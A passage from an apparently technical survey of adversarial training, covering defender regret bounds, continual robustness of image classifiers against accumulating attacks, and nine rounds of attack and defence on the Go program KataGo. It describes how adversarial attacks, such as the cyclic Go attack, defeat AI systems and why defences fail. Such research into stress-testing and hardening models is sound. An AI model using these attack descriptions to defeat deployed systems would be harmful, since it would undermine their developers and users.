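Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because the marginal strategies of any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. A more general result by MacQueen and Wright implies that, in these games, if no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by ignoring the coordinator, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ against the marginal strategies. In a general-sum game, a developer should judge a correlated equilibrium by how well the defender's marginal strategy performs against the worst attack, and joint PSRO doesn't optimize that value.

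### What the defender can still count on

The guarantee that average play converges to equilibrium fails in general-sum games, because its proof needs the two players' payoffs to cancel when we add their regrets. The bound on each player's own regret still holds. The defender's bound holds whatever the attacker wants, because the defender's regret is calculated without the attacker's payoffs.

Let $u(p,j)$ be the defender's expected payoff from mixture $p$ against attack $j$, and let $v$ be the highest payoff that any mixture can guarantee, which is 1 in the lenient–strict game. If the defender plays $p_t$ against attack $j_t$ in round $t$ and its regret after $T$ rounds is $R_T$, then

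$$\frac1T\sum_t u(p_t,j_t)\;=\;\max_i\frac1T\sum_t u(i,j_t)-\frac{R_T}{T}\;\ge\;v-\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

The inequality holds because the guaranteed mixture earns at least $v$ in every round, and the best fixed defence in hindsight does at least as well as any mixture.

If the defender uses multiplicative weights and payoffs lie between −10 and 3, its regret per round after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.08. Its average payoff is therefore at least 0.92 against any sequence of attacks. If every attack is mild, its average payoff is at least 2.92, far more than the strict defence would earn.

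However, a defender can suffer many severe attacks and still have a low average loss. Suppose an attacker sends 9,000 mild attacks followed by 1,000 severe ones. After the mild phase, the lenient defence leads the strict one by 18,000 points. Each severe attack reduces that lead by 11, so the lenient defence finishes 7,000 points ahead and the defender plays it almost every time. The defender takes the full loss from nearly all of the 1,000 severe attacks, yet its average loss is about 1.7 and the bound holds. The bound also compares the defender only with defences it already has, and it applies only if the defender keeps adapting, so it doesn't cover a model that a developer trains, freezes and releases.

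For a fixed defender, the developer can calculate the cautious strategy, the mixture with the highest guaranteed payoff. To do so, it ignores the attacker's aims and solves the zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. With $p_i$ as the probability of defence $i$, this is the linear program

$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(i,j)\ge v\ \text{ for every attack } j .$$

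This gives the game a single value and interchangeable equilibria, which the general-sum game lacked. Double oracle and PSRO regain their earlier guarantees, which still depend on good best responses. In the lenient–strict game, the solution is to be strict.

In training, this means rewarding the attacker for the harm it does by the developer's own measure. Suppose double oracle starts again from the lenient defence and the mild attack, but the attacker's payoff is now the negative of the defender's. The severe attack then earns 10 instead of −3, so it enters the pool in the first round. The defender responds with the strict defence in the second round, and neither side can improve in the third. If an attack can also make the defender less useful, for instance by causing it to refuse legitimate requests, the attacker's reward should include that harm too.

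A cautious defender gives up some payoff when attackers are less hostile than it assumes. Brückner and colleagues call the worst-case assumption overly pessimistic for this reason. In the lenient–strict game, the strict defence earns 2 less than the lenient one against each mild attack and 11 more against each severe one, so leniency has the higher expected payoff only if fewer than 2 attacks in 13 are severe. The developer has to estimate the share of severe attacks from something other than the training game.

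## Do image classifiers forget old attacks when new ones are added?

Image classifiers forget old attacks quickly if the developer trains them only on the newest one, and forget much less if training still includes the old ones. In one experiment, a classifier trained against an attack that distorts the image classified 55% of distorted images correctly. After training on two more attacks, it classified only 4% correctly. When the developer kept the distortion attack in the training mix, accuracy on distorted images stayed near 57%.

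In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the attacker always had the same set of allowed changes. In the experiments below, the set itself grows as researchers discover new types of attack:

- An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount.
- An $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an $\ell_1$ attack limits the sum of the changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.
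- StAdv, a spatial distortion, moves pixels slightly so that the picture bends.
- ReColor shifts the picture's colours.

To add an attack to the pool, the developer stores its search procedure rather than a fixed set of altered images. The developer can therefore rerun an old attack against the current model at any time.

### A standard for keeping up with new attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, write $K(t)$ for the set of attacks known at time $t$. They measure a model $h$ by its union loss:

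$$\mathcal{L}(h,t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h(P(x,y,h)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $P(x,y,h)$ is the altered input that attack $P$ produces from $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Only the most damaging known attack counts for each input. The matching accuracy measure is union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every known attack. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It can be lower, because different attacks may fool the model on different images. If accuracy is 80% under each of two attacks, union accuracy can be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

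The goal, called continual adaptive robustness, comes from an earlier position paper, *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). It has two loss tolerances, $\delta_{\text{known}}$ and a larger $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, and a recovery period $\Delta t$. The union loss may be as high as $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$ for $\Delta t$ after an attack is discovered, and must be at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$ at all other times. Suppose the tolerances are error rates of 50% and 80% and the recovery period is a week. A model whose error rate jumps from 45% to 75% when a new attack is discovered still meets the standard if the developer brings the rate down to 50% or less within the week.

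The model therefore needs some resistance to unseen attacks, and the developer needs a fast way to update it. However, the tolerances stay fixed as the pool grows, and adding an attack can never lower a given model's union loss. The definition does not guarantee that a network can keep meeting the standard indefinitely.

### What to train on after each discovery

The simplest option is to retrain from scratch on all known attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two objectives for this. The average objective trains on every attack's version of each image, and the maximum objective trains only on the version with the highest loss, which directly targets the union loss. Both run every attack on every image, so each pass through the data takes longer as attacks are added. Picking one attack at random for each batch of images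 avoids the slowdown.

Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune, which means training the existing model for a short time. Dai and colleagues compare three schedules:

- Newest only uses just the attack that has arrived most recently.
- Worst attack applies the maximum objective to all known attacks.
- Sampled by error, a method from Croce and Hein, picks one attack per batch with a probability proportional to the model's recent average loss under it. If the loss is 2 under one attack and 1 under another, the first gets two thirds of the batches.

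The last two schedules replay old attacks. Sampling by error gives more weight to attacks that still fool the classifier, much as a meta-solver does, but it doesn't require solving a game.

### Four attacks on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data against $\ell_2$ attacks. They then added distortion, $\ell_\infty$ and recolouring attacks in that order, fine-tuning for ten passes after each. The table gives accuracy in percent, with parentheses around figures for attacks not yet used in training.

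| Round and schedule | $\ell_2$ | Distortion | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | Union, known attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0**, initial training | 69.7 | (2.1) | (28.4) | (44.9) | 69.7 | 8.7 |
| **1**, newest only | 45.5 | 54.5 | (6.1) | (42.0) | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| **1**, sampled by error | 57.9 | 54.3 | (14.4) | (51.1) | 48.1 | 2.4 |
| **1**, worst attack | 57.1 | 58.7 | (12.5) | (49.0) | 51.3 | 4.0 |
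| **2**, newest only | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | (63.5) | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| **2**, sampled by error | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | (62.5) | 29.0 | 2.3 |
| **2**, worst attack | 65.6 | 56.7 | 36.9 | (65.7) | 35.2 | 5.6 |
| **3**, newest only | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| **3**, sampled by error | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| **3**, worst attack | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

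Under the newest-only schedule, resistance to distortion nearly disappears, and union accuracy falls as a result. Training for 25 passes per round instead of ten didn't help, and the final union accuracy was 1.9%. The Go defenders, which kept training on old games, retained their earlier defences.

How much a classifier forgets depends on how similar the attacks are. Accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell to 45.5% after training against distortion, but returned to 70.5% after training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, without further training on $\ell_2$ attacks. Both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks limit changes to pixel values, so training on one helps with the other.

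Adding attacks to the training pool sometimes lowered and sometimes raised accuracy under attacks the model had not yet seen. Learning to resist distortion reduced accuracy under the still-unseen $\ell_\infty$ attack from 28% to between 6% and 14%. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks then raised accuracy under recolouring above 60% before the model had trained on it, and training on recolouring itself added only four to six points.

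### Do the attacks conflict in principle?

Under the worst-attack schedule, the same network could resist distortion and the later attacks together, so most of the loss under newest-only training was avoidable. But Tramèr and Boneh proved that some conflicts are unavoidable, using a simple two-class dataset. Like the synthetic data of Balcan and colleagues, it has one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak ones. In Tramèr and Boneh's version, each weak feature has a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\eta$ in the positive class and $-\eta$ in the negative class.

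With 10,000 weak features, $\eta=0.02$ and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of the features' sum is right about 98% of the time on clean data. In this example, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04, and the $\ell_1$ attacker can make changes that add up to 2.

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers all the weak features of a positive input by 0.04, so their means become $-0.02$. The strong feature still usually points to the positive class. The $\ell_1$ attacker uses its whole perturbation budget to reverse the strong feature of a negative input, so that this feature also usually points to the positive class, while the weak features keep their means of $-0.02$. The two altered inputs have the same distribution. Any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1, because an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the classes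 swapped, so the average error across the two attacks is at least one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh also prove a nearly identical limit for $\ell_\infty$ attacks combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. They caution that the data in their proofs are much simpler than real images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their networks trained against several attacks usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each attack alone.

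The worst result was on MNIST with all three norms. The network seemed to resist $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks but had only learned to make its gradients useless to an attacker, a failure called gradient masking. Attacks that don't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Even a network with high union accuracy may be vulnerable, because an attacker can combine attack types. A partial rotation together with weaker $\ell_\infty$ noise fooled some models more often than either attack at full strength.

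In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the conflict appears mainly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. A network trained only on those attacks reached 51.4% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for the worst-attack model in the last row of the table.

### Limiting how far an attack moves the logits

Dai and colleagues looked for a way to reduce forgetting that also helps against unseen attacks. Their theorem concerns a model's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the list of logits, $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ the inputs that two attacks can reach from $x$, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ the average losses under those attacks, with $L_1\ge L_2$. For $n$ randomly drawn examples, with high probability,

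$$L_1(h)-L_2(h)\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D_n$$

where $D_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $M$ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move.

The proof compares the losses on the worst input under each attack. These losses differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the two inputs' logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits. Replacing each of these distances with the largest its attack can cause gives the bound. For cross-entropy, $M$ is $\sqrt2$, so if the attacks move the logits by at most 0.3 and 0.5 on average, the average losses differ by at most about 1.13 plus the sampling error.

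This suggests adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $C$ belongs to the attack used for the current batch, and $\lambda$ sets the regularization strength. Dai and colleagues call this adversarial $\ell_2$ regularization. They approximate the maximum with a single optimisation step to save time.

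The theorem supports the penalty only loosely. It compares two attacks on one fixed model, so it doesn't limit how much resistance the model loses during fine-tuning. The bound also depends on how far the second attack moves the logits, which the developer can't measure or penalise before discovering that attack. A model with the same logits for every image would have a gap of zero, so training still needs the ordinary loss to make the classifier useful.

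The penalty had a large effect on CIFAR-10, in the same sequence as before:

| Round and schedule, with penalty | $\ell_2$ | Distortion | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | Union, known attacks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0**, initial training | 69.8 | (48.2) | (34.0) | (65.5) | 69.8 | 17.2 |
| **1**, newest only | 62.2 | 61.5 | (21.4) | (70.9) | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| **1**, sampled by error | 59.2 | 65.1 | (15.4) | (63.3) | 55.8 | 3.5 |
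| **2**, newest only | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | (68.6) | 36.7 | 2.3 |
| **2**, sampled by error | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | (72.2) | 35.7 | 2.9 |
| **3**, newest only | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| **3**, sampled by error | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

With the penalty, the model's accuracy on distorted images was 48.2% before it had been trained on any, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 91.2% to 89.4%. The penalty slowed forgetting under the newest-only schedule but didn't stop it. By the last round, replay without the penalty gave higher union accuracy (29.4%) than the penalty without replay (19.2%). Using both came within about a percentage point of the worst-attack schedule and took less than half as long in the last round.

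Dai and colleagues also tested the penalty at each stage separately. When they used it only in initial training against $\ell_2$ attacks, average accuracy over 12 attack types rose from 44% to 49%. Union accuracy over the same attacks rose from 0.1% to 5.9%, so the model still misclassified about 94% of images under at least one attack. Using random noise instead of the worst-case change worked about as well at this stage, but it reduced accuracy under the original attack.

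The fine-tuning experiments covered 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The penalty improved union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.7 points, but reduced accuracy on clean images. Random noise lowered union accuracy for many pairs.

### Does fine-tuning catch up with training from scratch?

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning comes close to training from scratch, and it does better with one order of attacks. The next table gives union accuracy over all four attacks at the end of each sequence. The second sequence starts with $\ell_\infty$ attacks, followed by distortion, recolouring and $\ell_2$.

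| | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ first | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ first | ImageNette, $\ell_2$ first | ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ first | CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ first | CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no updates | 1.2 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 50.3 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Newest only | 2.5 | 15.8 | 22.6 | 50.3 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Sampled by error | 29.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 50.6 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
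| Sampled by error, with penalty | 34.9 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.0 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Worst attack | 36.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| From scratch, maximum objective | 37.4 | 37.4 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 18.7 | 19.2 |

The sequence that began with $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave the better result in every comparison, even though both sequences ended with the same pool. The pool alone therefore doesn't determine the final robustness. On ImageNette, the $\ell_\infty$ model already had a union accuracy of 50.3% before any updates, and three rounds of newest-only training left it unchanged.

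In the second CIFAR-10 sequence, worst-attack fine-tuning beat training from scratch by four points, although both used the maximum objective. Training from scratch therefore did not find the best classifier possible with that network. On the other two datasets, training from scratch did better, by 13 points on ImageNette when the sequence started with $\ell_2$. The penalty did not help in the first CIFAR-100 sequence and made almost no difference in the second. Dai and colleagues report one figure per setting with no error bars, so differences of a point or two may not mean much.

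Their claim that regularised fine-tuning can outperform training from scratch on CIFAR-10 rests on average accuracy over the four attacks, which was 58.9% for regularised fine-tuning and 54.5% for the best model trained from scratch. Regularised fine-tuning had lower union accuracy, at 34.9% compared with 37.4%.

Fine-tuning saves the most time when the developer has to update the model repeatedly. Training from scratch on all four CIFAR-10 attacks took 61 hours with the maximum objective, while the entire regularised fine-tuning sequence took 27. Random sampling from scratch took 13 hours and reached a union accuracy of 30.8%. But retraining from scratch with random sampling each time a new attack was discovered would take about 43 hours in total, while fine-tuning without the penalty, with attacks sampled by error, would take about 16.

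### Longer sequences

Four attacks is a short sequence, and earlier tests often used even fewer. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) showed that adapting to new attacks can erase resistance to old ones. It proposed AIR, a method that needs no stored data because it keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's around the current training images. *SHIELD* (2025) points out that tests of AIR covered only two or three attacks.

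*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) tested sequences of five and seven attacks on ImageNet. After the five-attack sequence, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 58% under the last attack and 46% to 50% under the earlier ones. The paper's system, DDeR, had an accuracy of 67% to 70% under all five. DDeR gives each attack its own router, a small component that chooses among shared groups of extra parameters, and a separate network decides which router handles each image.

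These sequences contain more attacks but not much more variety. Several of the attacks search in different ways for the same kind of small pixel change, so resistance to one should carry over to the next. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023), whose attacks all stay within the same $\ell_\infty$ limits. DDeR was also tested on a sequence of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, with a reported union accuracy of 38.2%. For all seven methods in that comparison, union accuracy equals accuracy under $\ell_1$ to two decimal places. That would require every image classified correctly under the $\ell_1$ attack to be classified correctly under the other two as well. If the figures are instead the lowest of the three accuracies, they are only upper limits on the true union accuracies.

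Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, using 21 attacks, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. They first fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on one attack at a time, for three passes each, and recorded how accuracy changed under the others. Training on pixel-change attacks improved accuracy under most other attacks, but training on most of those other attacks reduced accuracy under pixel changes. The total loss in accuracy was larger than the total gain.

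They attribute the forgetting to parameter drift. Suppose the model has finished training on one attack, and training on a second moves its parameters by $\Delta\theta$. To a second-order approximation, the average loss over both attacks still falls if

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert<\frac{2\,\lVert\nabla R\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $R$ is that average loss, $\psi$ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the second attack's loss, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of $R$. The more the two gradients disagree, the less the developer can safely train on one attack before returning to the other.

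Their method, CAS, therefore switches attacks often. It favours attacks whose recent use has reduced losses, including losses under other attacks, and adds a bonus for attacks it has rarely tried. All 21 attacks were known from the start of the experiments, and the main measure was a weighted average of accuracies, which can hide a complete failure against one attack. On CIFAR-10 that average was 51.8% for CAS, 51.5% for sampling by error, 51.4% for random sampling and 51.2% for cycling in a fixed order. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the choice of schedule hardly mattered. It mattered more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where CAS averaged 57.8% and the fixed order 53.0%. Running all 21 attacks at every step took about 20 times as long as sampling one and gave similar accuracy.

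Wang, Wei and colleagues also prove that training with sampled attacks converges at a rate of $1/t$ after $t$ steps, if the step size shrinks suitably. The proof assumes a form of strong convexity, which deep networks lack. It also assumes that every mixture of attacks used in training moves the parameters towards the same point. With smooth losses and a changing mixture, this can hold only if the same parameters are best for every mixture, which rules out much of the conflict between attacks that the method is meant to manage.

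All these methods assume the developer can generate plenty of examples of each new attack, but after a real incident there may be only a few. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses that case by replaying synthetic internal features that stand in for earlier attacks, and reports higher accuracy than existing methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

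## Could repeated rounds make a superhuman Go program robust?

Nine rounds did not make KataGo robust, although they made it harder to beat when it searched deeply. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker lures KataGo into building a closed ring around some of the attacker's stones, and KataGo rates the ring as safe until it can no longer save the ring.

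Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, discovered this weakness by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the weights. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. They blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained again, which produced the cyclic attack.

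A Go program's strength depends on its *visits*, the number of steps its search takes before each move. The cyclic attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. At both settings, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker that beats it loses to amateurs, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues began with the same KataGo network (defender 0) and the original cyclic attacker (attacker 0). In each round they fine-tuned the latest defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. They stopped when the defender's win rate levelled off, and picked a version from a stable stretch of training. They then fine-tuned the latest attacker against this new defender. The attacker trained against easy versions of the defender first. Each time its win rate passed a threshold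 of 75% or more, it moved to a harder version, usually one with twice as many visits.

An attacker's training was supposed to end when it won most games at some target number of visits or used up its compute budget, but in practice the rule changed from round to round. The table lists the compute used in each round, in GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day), and the highest number of defender visits each attacker reached in training.

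| Round | Defender, GPU-days | Attacker, GPU-days | Highest defender visits in attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

(The first attacker actually took 703 GPU-days. The 238 is an estimate of the cost without a configuration mistake.)

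The first two attackers progressed until simulating the defender's search took a lot of compute, so Tseng and colleagues stopped training them. Progress slowed in round 4. From round 6, the researchers no longer expected attackers to reach high visit counts, so they planned to train each one for a roughly fixed number of steps. They were unsure whether a defender learns anything useful from attackers this weak. They trained attacker 9 for longer because they used it only to test defender 9, not to train another defender.

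### Who beats whom

Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, a defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but it rarely won every game, even though the attackers play badly by ordinary standards. With only a few visits, every defender remained easy to beat. Any attacker that could beat a given defender could also beat all the defenders before it.

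Newer attackers and defenders both beat their older opponents, so there was no sign of the cycling that occurs in the three-by-three game or the linear classifier, where an old attack starts working again. The defenders probably kept beating old attackers because old games stayed in their training data, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned. The attackers' old games dropped out of the data in every round, so their new attacks must also work on older networks.

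Despite this steady progress, attackers could still beat the defenders. Attacker 9 won 42% of its games against defender 9 even at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two new attackers against defender 9, neither of which had met defenders 1 to 8. The *atari attacker* started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, but it learned a cyclic attack anyway. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move, and lets the defender build a ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. At the end, the attacker threatens to split one of the joints. The defender could save the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari, but it repairs the joint instead and loses the ring.

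The *stalling attacker* started from the finished cyclic attacker, the same ancestor as attackers 1 to 9. It passes for its first few moves and then builds a ring much like the original one.

The next table gives the win rates of these attackers and several others described below. The last column gives the compute used to train each attacker and its ancestors, as a share of the compute used to train the defender.

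| Defender | Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Defender 9 | Attacker 9 | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Defender 9 | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Defender 9 | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Continuous | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
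| KataGo, May 2024 | Big | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The attackers used 600 visits in all these games, slightly more than the defenders in the first column of results. This difference doesn't explain their wins, because even with no search, the gift, atari and stalling attackers won between 13% and 29% of games against defenders using 512 visits.

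The nine rounds also made the program somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The original KataGo network won 66% of its games against defender 9 when both used 4,096 visits, though defender 9 remained far stronger than any human.

### Did attacks become more expensive?

At high visit counts, attacks on defender 9 took more compute and won less often. The original attack took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The best attacker against defender 9 at that setting took 7,337 GPU-days, including all its ancestors, and won 59%. The two fresh attackers used much less compute but almost never won at 4,096 visits.

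There is no sign of such an increase at low visit counts. The atari attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, fewer than the original attacker needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

The results from the two fresh attackers don't prove that training an attacker to beat defender 9 at high visit counts takes a lot of compute, because training progress is hard to predict. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari attacker's progress had slowed by the end of its run, but it might have made a similar jump later. Attacker 9 trained only against defenders with up to 512 visits, yet its attack worked at 65,536, so strong attacks at that level exist. It might be possible to find one in fewer than 7,337 GPU-days, without nine rounds of earlier attackers.

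The compute shares in the table also depend on what goes into them. Defender 9's total is 28,296 GPU-days:

- 21,681 for KataGo's original training
- 2,223 for the original attacker
- about 4,110 for attackers 1 to 8
- 282 for the nine defenders themselves

The atari attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of this total. But they are about a fifth of the compute the developer used to make the network robust, including training attackers, and five times what the defenders' own robustness training took. The 5% share is small largely because KataGo needed so much compute to learn Go. To judge whether robustness training is working, a developer would do better to compare how much compute attacks take before and after it.

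Attackers can also reuse one another's work. The "big" attacker in the table took 3,671 GPU-days, but 3,378 of these had gone into an earlier attacker. Anyone who already had that attacker needed only 293 more, or 0.7% of the defender's compute. People can copy some attacks without any training compute. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the big attacker's games and then beat KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, without computer help during play. Copying the "continuous" attack was harder and took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The compute needed for an attack therefore measures how hard a weakness is to find, but it is a poor measure of how safe the defender is once somebody has published that weakness.

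Tseng and colleagues use two further measures. By one of them, a program is *human-robust* if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary player could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring itself.

The other measure, *inference-compute robustness*, is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. The baseline is the program's results against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If extra search helps less against an attacker than against this copy, the program is bad at correcting the mistakes the attacker causes. Defender 9 falls short of this baseline against attacker 9, whose win rate dropped only from 59% to 42% when the defender searched sixteen times as much. Against the atari attacker, extra search helps a great deal.

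### Hand-picked positions and a different architecture

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had been defending the program by starting some of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of self-play from December 2022, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker against this network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

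Two more attackers beat the December 2023 network. The continuous attacker used another cyclic attack. The gift attacker used a new trick in which KataGo gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Wu added positions from both to the training data in February 2024. By May the continuous attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's had dropped from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the big attacker, which is named after its large, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

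This was in effect iterated adversarial training on a slower schedule, with a person choosing the examples, and it had the same result. Each update stopped the known attacks, and fresh attackers then found new ones. The fresh attack on the later network took 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, compared with 1,098 for the continuous attack on the earlier one. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the continuous attacker's slow training schedule and bad luck, and don't think the later network was weaker.

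KataGo has newer networks than these. In May 2024 the project began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, and training was still under way in May 2026, according to KataGo's release notes. The current program may be more or less vulnerable than the versions they tested.

Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness either. KataGo and the other Go programs known to be vulnerable use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A ring can be much larger than a neighbourhood, so this design was an obvious suspect. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at the level of a strong professional. The original cyclic attacker, which had never met it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker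 won 78% at 65,536. (The compute share of 467% is so high because the transformer had relatively little training and the figure includes the original attacker.)

In one test position, the error depended on a ring of stones. Black is winning on the 11-by-11 board, but the transformer at 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right.

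*ResTNet* (2024) alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This significantly reduced the published cyclic attacker's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. However, the test used only a known attacker, which KataGo also withstood after training on hand-picked positions.

### Why did nine rounds fail?

Conflicting aims do not explain why superhuman Go programs are vulnerable, because Go is zero-sum. Tseng and colleagues also point out that Go has no basic trade-off between playing well and being robust.

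The need for a mixed strategy is not a convincing explanation either. A finite game where both players see the whole board always has an optimal strategy that uses no randomness. A limited network might not be able to represent that strategy, so drawing a defender at random before each game could still help. But attacker 9 can beat every defender, even at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of its win rates against the members, so it can't fall below the lowest of them.

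A mixture of separately trained programs might do better. The atari attacker won only 4% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits, and the continuous attacker won 5% against defender 9. Choosing between those two networks at random would roughly halve each attack's win rate. This would help less against attacker 9, which won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits without having trained on it. Nobody has trained an attacker against such a mixture.

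There is direct evidence that the attackers were poor best responses. Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders once those defenders had 16 or more visits. Someone who ended training when the newest attacker failed would have stopped at round 5 and declared success. Attacker 9 later beat defenders 5, 6 and 8 at high visit counts, so better attacks existed and training had missed them. Double oracle's guarantee assumes that training never misses a better attack.

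Weak attackers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the first two attackers were strong and the defenders trained against them still lost to the next attacker. Tseng and colleagues also tested the defenders against the continuous attacker, which had no part in the nine rounds. Defenders 1 to 4 got steadily better at beating it, but later defenders improved no further. Defender 5 trained against attacker 4, which had the longest run of any attacker, so a weak opponent probably doesn't explain why its improvement stopped, though weak opponents may explain why the defenders after it learned little.

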